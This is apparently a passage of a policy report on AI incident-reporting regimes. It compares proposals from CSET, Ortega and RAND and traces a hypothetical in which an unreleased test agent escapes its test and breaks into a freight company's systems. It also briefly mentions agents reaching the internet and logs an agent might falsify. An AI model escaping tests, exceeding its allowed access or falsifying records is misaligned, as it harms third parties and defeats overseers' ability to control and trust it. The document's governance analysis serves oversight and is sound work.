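The FAA found in 1975 that pilots would not confide in the agency that disciplined them. The AI Office is in a similar position because it receives reports of serious incidents and also advises on whether to fine the companies that send them. Most enforcers try to solve this by promising smaller penalties to those who report their own violations, and the size of the reduction needed can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

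Suppose a company would pay a fine *F* if someone else discovered its violation, and the probability of discovery is *p*. If it reports the violation itself, it pays a fraction *r* of the fine. Reporting is cheaper when

*rF* < *pF*, or simply *r* < *p*.

If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out about an incident, a company gains by reporting it only if the regulator cuts the fine by more than 80%. Tripling the fine for concealment lowers the required cut to just over 40%. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and publicity, which would make companies more reluctant to report, and the fact that some companies report because they think it right. Still, it suggests that a modest cut will not persuade a developer that holds the only logs. Audits that raise the chance of discovery would let the regulator offer a smaller cut.

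NERC enforces the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards and also runs its information-sharing centre, to which utilities report attacks and suspicious activity. It forbids the centre's staff from sharing what they learn with its enforcement staff. But both groups work for the same chief executive, and utilities were wary for years of telling the centre too much, so NERC had to strengthen the separation.

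The AI Office could adopt a similar barrier for near misses, which the Act does not require anyone to report. One team would receive the reports and warn other developers, and a published rule would stop it from sharing them with the staff who prepare fines. The Office should not extend this protection to serious incidents, which the Act requires developers to report. The Commission could hardly enforce that duty if its investigators could not read the reports.

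## Proposals for dividing the work, traced through one incident

Besides barriers inside a single agency, researchers have proposed complete systems that assign collecting reports, investigating incidents and enforcing rules to particular bodies. Three of the most developed come from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University; Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation; and RAND, a policy research organisation.

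### The complete designs

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and anyone harmed by an AI system could also submit reports. The reports would go to a body outside the company, such as a government agency or a professional association. CSET calls the scheme "federated", meaning that one government authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies and private organisations adapt them. A transport regulator and a health regulator could then use different forms and still produce data that can be combined.

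Dixon and Frase propose a separate agency to investigate significant incidents and recommend safety rules. They also want AI systems to carry something like a flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of the model's technical data during an incident. They leave most questions about enforcement open.

Their case for mandatory reporting rests partly on hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, but this narrower scope seems unlikely to explain a 63-fold gap.

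Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives almost everything to one government agency:

1. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document.
2. The developer notifies the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
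3. The agency can demand access to the system and its records to find the cause. It can then order every relevant developer to change its procedures, including those that had no incident.

The most original part is the definition of an incident, which covers near misses without asking an engineer to guess whether an event could have led to a catastrophe. Ortega points to similar rules elsewhere, such as the requirement that genetic engineering laboratories tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if it came nowhere near making anyone ill. However, a developer can reduce what it must report by claiming less, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims.

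Ortega's regime covers only systems already available to the public, though he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. If OpenAI had been required to claim that its tests kept agents off the internet, its team's observation in May would have been reportable at once.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, examines seven American compliance regimes and sketches four governance models for AI security, meaning the protection of AI models from theft, misuse and tampering. The strictest would fine developers from $100,000 for a late incident report to $10 million or more, plus daily penalties, for systemic failures.

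| Design | Who collects | Who investigates | Who enforces | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | An independent body, under common federal requirements | A separate investigation agency | Left open; presumably existing regulators | Participating bodies, policymakers and researchers |
| Ortega | One government agency | The same agency | The same agency | The agency, plus police and threatened companies where necessary |
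| RAND 1: government standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, within 72 hours | The institute's inspectors | The institute, which can fine developers or halt training | The institute; the public gets yearly totals and the names of companies that fail to comply |
| RAND 2: approval for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for government | Accredited private assessors | The office, by withdrawing approval | The office, which can alert agencies using the model |
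| RAND 3: industry certification | An industry consortium | Accredited private auditors | The consortium, by withdrawing certification | The consortium; the public sees who is certified |
| RAND 4: self-regulation with government help | Nobody in particular | Each company | Nobody | Whatever companies and government choose to share |

Mitch and colleagues rate the first model highest for security and likely compliance, but also consider it the most burdensome. They don't say which model is best, because that depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Their case studies give two reasons to doubt the third and fourth models. When the US health department began auditing organisations that had assessed their own data security, it found widespread non-compliance. And industry-run regimes such as NERC's still rely on government-authorised powers, which no AI consortium has.

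An agent's escape from an internal test would not fit well into two of the three proposals. Ortega's regime would not cover it because the public wasn't using the system. RAND's examples of reportable incidents are unauthorised access, stolen data and compromised critical systems, which mostly describe attacks on the developer rather than attacks by its agents. CSET's voluntary and citizen channels would accept a report, but Dixon and Frase leave for later the list of incidents that must be reported.

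### The incident

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent. On a Saturday, the agent gets out of the test and enters a freight company's computer system. It hurts nobody and takes no personal data. An engineer at the developer notices nine days later, on a Monday. The days below count from that Monday, so day 4 is the Friday.

**A government regime with a harm threshold.** This version uses California's rules as they stood in December 2026 and assumes the freight company notices nothing until a journalist calls in month 6.

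| Time | Who knows | Who can secure the evidence | Who can compel action | Who has learned anything | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer | The developer | Nobody who knows | The developer's engineers | Existing rules |
| Day 4 | The developer | The developer | Nobody who knows | The developer's engineers | Existing rules |
| Day 15 | The developer; no report is due, because nobody was hurt | The developer | Nobody who knows | The developer's engineers | Existing rules |
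| Day 30 | The developer | The developer, if it has kept its logs | Nobody who knows | The developer's engineers | Existing rules; deletion of logs assumed |
| Month 6 | The freight company and the public | The attorney general or a court, if anything is left | The attorney general, if the developer broke the law; a court, if the freight company sues | Other developers, from the news | Powers exist; the journalist is assumed |

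American courts can penalise a company for destroying records once it could foresee a lawsuit, so a well-advised developer would keep its logs. But nobody checks whether it did unless someone sues, and the freight company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about.

The result might be slightly better in Europe. A developer that considered the break-in a serious cybersecurity breach would report it within five days under the Code of Practice. The Commission could then demand documents, but the developer would still investigate itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires authorities to take measures after a serious incident with a high-risk system, but lets the Commission decide whether to intervene over a general-purpose model. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

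**An industry exchange alone.** Here the developer has joined SAFE and follows its draft deadlines.

| Time | Who knows | Who can secure the evidence | Who can compel action | Who has learned anything | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer | The developer, which has promised to preserve it | Nobody | The developer's engineers | Draft rule |
| Day 4 | The exchange and the freight company | The developer and the freight company, each for its own records | Nobody, unless the freight company goes to court | The exchange's analysts | Draft rule; court powers exist |
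| Day 15 | Other members, if the exchange has warned them | The same two companies | The same | Members that have checked their own tests | Assumed |
| Day 30 | The public, unless the developer invokes legal constraints | The same two companies | The same | Anyone who reads the report | Draft rule |
| Month 6 | The exchange has had an update on repairs since day 90 | The same two companies | The exchange could expel the developer | Members that have adopted new controls | Draft rule; expulsion assumed |

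Far more people learn about the incident through the exchange, and sooner. But if the developer blames a configuration error and leaves out that a manager ignored an alarm, the exchange has no way to check. The exchange also depends on voluntary membership.

**A neutral recipient, an investigator and a regulator.** This version assumes a new law. If an agent acts on an outside system without permission, the developer must warn the system's owner within a day of identifying it and send a short factual notice to the neutral recipient within 72 hours. The recipient forwards the notice to the investigator and the regulator. The developer can also send the recipient a candid analysis, which the regulator may not use against the developer. The investigator has powers like the NTSB's.

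| Time | Who knows | Who can secure the evidence | Who can compel action | Who has learned anything | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer | The developer, under a legal duty | Nobody who knows | The developer's engineers | Assumed |
| Day 4 | The freight company and all three bodies | The investigator, by order | The regulator, which could suspend similar tests | The recipient's analysts | Assumed; the 72 hours follow New York's law |
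| Day 15 | Other developers, from a warning that names nobody | The investigator, which has copies of the logs and the model | The regulator | Developers that have checked for the same weakness | Assumed; NASA's alerts are the model |
| Day 30 | The public, from a preliminary account | The investigator | The regulator | Testers and customers as well | Assumed; the NTSB works to a similar schedule |
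| Month 6 | The public | The investigator | The regulator, which can check the repairs | Everyone, though the cause may still be provisional | Assumed |

Almost all of this would need legislation. The closest existing option is the voluntary federal channel, where a developer could already report the break-in as a control incident.

The table also shows the best case for this arrangement. An investigator with limited staff might reasonably decline to open a full inquiry into a break-in that did no damage, and instead keep the evidence and wait to see whether the recipient found similar cases. If it did open a full inquiry, that might take a year or more, and the developer could have replaced the model several times by then. The warning on day 15 may therefore be more useful than the final report.

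None of the three arrangements shortens the nine days before detection, and nine days is optimistic, since Anthropic needed 72 days to find its false police tip. After that long, the freight company might have deleted its server logs, leaving the developer's records as the only evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. They might notice an escape sooner than an outside body could, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that Amodei's proposal would rest on a voluntary contract.

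Evidence can also change between day 4 and month 6. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports be confidential and, ideally, tamper-evident. The developer could do this by putting a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs in the first notice. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the files, that changes if anyone alters them. The investigator could later use it to check that the logs hadn't changed, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over their contents on day 4. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal anything that an agent had falsified before it was made.

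### When a confidential report must reach the regulator

NASA passes a pilot's name to other agencies only if the report concerns an accident or a crime. That rule would be hard to apply to the freight company's case, because lawyers could argue that the break-in was a crime, an accident or neither.

It seems better to divide the information than the incidents. All three bodies get the facts, including when the agent got out, which systems it entered, who approved the test and whether an alarm sounded. The explanation, such as why an engineer thought the alarm was false, stays with the recipient, as under the American privilege for hospitals' safety analyses. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey of health care providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports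 from legal discovery. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and these came from doctors rather than companies.

The recipient should have to pass on the explanation as well if:

- someone is still in danger and the regulator needs the information to stop it;
- the analysis shows that the developer lied in the factual notice;
- the developer acted deliberately;
- a serious weakness remains open after a fixed period.

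The law should list these exceptions in advance and leave the recipient little discretion, because a developer that can't predict what will reach the regulator will write every report as if the regulator might read all of it. But a developer could also hide embarrassing facts in the confidential part, so the law would also have to specify what the notice must contain. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors helping to detect it.

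A referral is of little use if the regulator can ignore it. The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can raise concerns about a model, but according to *The Law of Stop* it has no power of its own to compel access or require action on its findings. A deadline for a public answer would help, like the 90 days the US Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB. Formal arrangements for referring information between institutions are rare enough that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes them in its checklist for assessing reporting systems.

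### Who warns the victim

The developer should warn the freight company, because nobody else knows about the incident on day 0. But the developer may not be able to tell who owns the system, and its lawyers will see the freight company as a possible plaintiff. The developer may also write to the wrong address, as OpenAI did with Services Australia.

So the recipient should call the freight company on day 4 to make sure the warning has reached someone who understands it. On the call, the recipient could also ask the company to save its server logs before they expire. If the agent had used a weakness in common software, the recipient could work out who else ran that software and warn them too, without saying how the weakness was found.

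Confidentiality shouldn't delay the warning. The freight company needs to know what happened to its system and whose agent did it, but it doesn't need the developer's candid analysis.

### Merging duplicate reports

The break-in could produce four reports, from the developer, the freight company, a cloud provider and a contractor that ran the test. A database that counted each report separately would make it look as if the developer had had four incidents, but one that kept only the first report would lose evidence. It makes sense to count the incident once and keep every report of it. The FAA's database of bird strikes on aircraft has the same problem, because it draws on at least 11 sources. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

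Analysts can match reports by time, by the systems involved and by what the agent did, provided the forms collect the same information. In a follow-up paper, CSET defined standard components for this purpose.

Matching reports of the same incident conflicts with keeping reporters anonymous. If an AI recipient removed the reporter's name early on, as NASA does, and the freight company reported the break-in two months later, the analysts might not realise that both reports described the same event. The recipient would have to keep the developer's identity in a separate, locked file until it had found the victim and the investigator had finished with the case. This is less private than NASA's method, but the developer has already given its name in the factual notice.

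A single point of entry would prevent some of the duplication. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of events as different as oil spills and railway accidents and forwards each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for one national database of AI incidents, and groups including the Federation of American Scientists have supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). For Britain, Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* proposed that a pilot database in the technology ministry start with the most urgent gap and eventually collect reports from all the country's regulators.

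### Who pays for the neutral body

A recipient with 50 staff, each costing $400,000 a year including overheads, would need $20 million a year. Six developers could easily pay that, at about $3.3 million each. It would be harder to stop funders from using the money as leverage.

Voluntary payments from developers are the worst option, since a company could stop paying after an embarrassing warning. Philanthropy avoids this problem, and METR's recent fundraising shows that money is available, but donors change priorities and some may have investments in AI companies. Government funding works for NASA's system, which the FAA mostly pays for, but it also exposes an organization to political pressure, as the repeated proposals to close the Chemical Safety Board show.

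Insurers are another possibility. Neely notes that they funded Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships in the nineteenth century, and Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical devices in 1894. They paid because they needed to know which ships were likely to sink and which devices were likely to start fires. But AI insurers would want to see the reports to set premiums, which would make developers less candid.

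A compulsory levy seems the best way to raise the money. A public authority would collect it from every covered developer in proportion to revenue, and the law would fix the budget for several years at a time. The levy should never depend on the number of reports, because companies would then pay more for reporting honestly.

Funding and a neutral operator do not guarantee reports, however. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the pilots' reporting system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. This low participation is the main reason to make at least the factual notice compulsory.

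### Sharing between countries

If the freight company were in Canada, the American recipient would need a contact there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty, including Canada, had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Canada does have an evaluation body that could receive reports. None of the twenty required anyone to combine reports from different developers, so even a country with a reporting duty might not notice that two companies had the same problem.

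Nuclear incidents are reported nationally first, then internationally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the international one. National bodies can then filter out what matters only locally and send on the rest. For AI, the equivalent would be a contact point in each country that takes urgent calls. The American contact point would tell the Canadian one, within hours, which company's system the agent had entered. Weeks later, it would send every country a description of the failure with the names removed. The candid analysis would stay in the United States, because American law could not stop a foreign court from using it.

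Countries would also have to agree on what is worth sending. Gomez (2026) cites OECD work showing that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that triggers for international escalation work only if it is clear who holds which data at each stage. In the freight company's case, only the developer would hold the data for the first nine days. An international trigger could not operate until the national system had obtained that data.

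The work may be able to begin without a treaty. Chatham House points out that existing organisations can adopt protocols without waiting for states to agree, and suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write one for cross-border AI incidents. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a more ambitious plan with six pillars, published by The Future Society. One of the plan's recommendations is a statutory right of access to incident data. This is probably harder to negotiate than a contact telephone number, but without it each country would depend on what developers chose to tell the others.

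### The case for a single public agency

Every transfer between bodies takes time and can go wrong. In the third arrangement, three organisations have to read the same notice on day 4, and each may assume that another is dealing with it. One agency could receive the notice, secure the logs and suspend the test on the same afternoon. Ortega mentions that the FAA was able to shut American airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center because it already had the authority.

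The small number of developers strengthens the argument for a single agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, says that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The same is probably true of investigations. Few people can work out why a frontier model misbehaved, and three bodies would compete to hire them. A single agency is also easier to hold responsible when it fails.

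Reporting to an enforcer can also work. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The companies may have become more careful because they feared having to report.

But data breaches often come to light anyway, because criminals use or sell what they steal. The break-in at the freight company might stay secret indefinitely, so the system depends much more on the developer's willingness to report it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on its own work. A single agency is also a single point of failure, because nobody else would have the logs if its leaders wanted to protect a favoured company.

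In the freight company's case, combining the investigator with the regulator would do little harm on day 4, when speed matters most and nobody yet suspects a bad rule, but combining the recipient with the regulator would make the candid analysis less likely to arrive at all. A government short of experts could therefore start with one agency that investigates and enforces, alongside a small neutral recipient, and make the investigator independent later, as Congress did with the NTSB.
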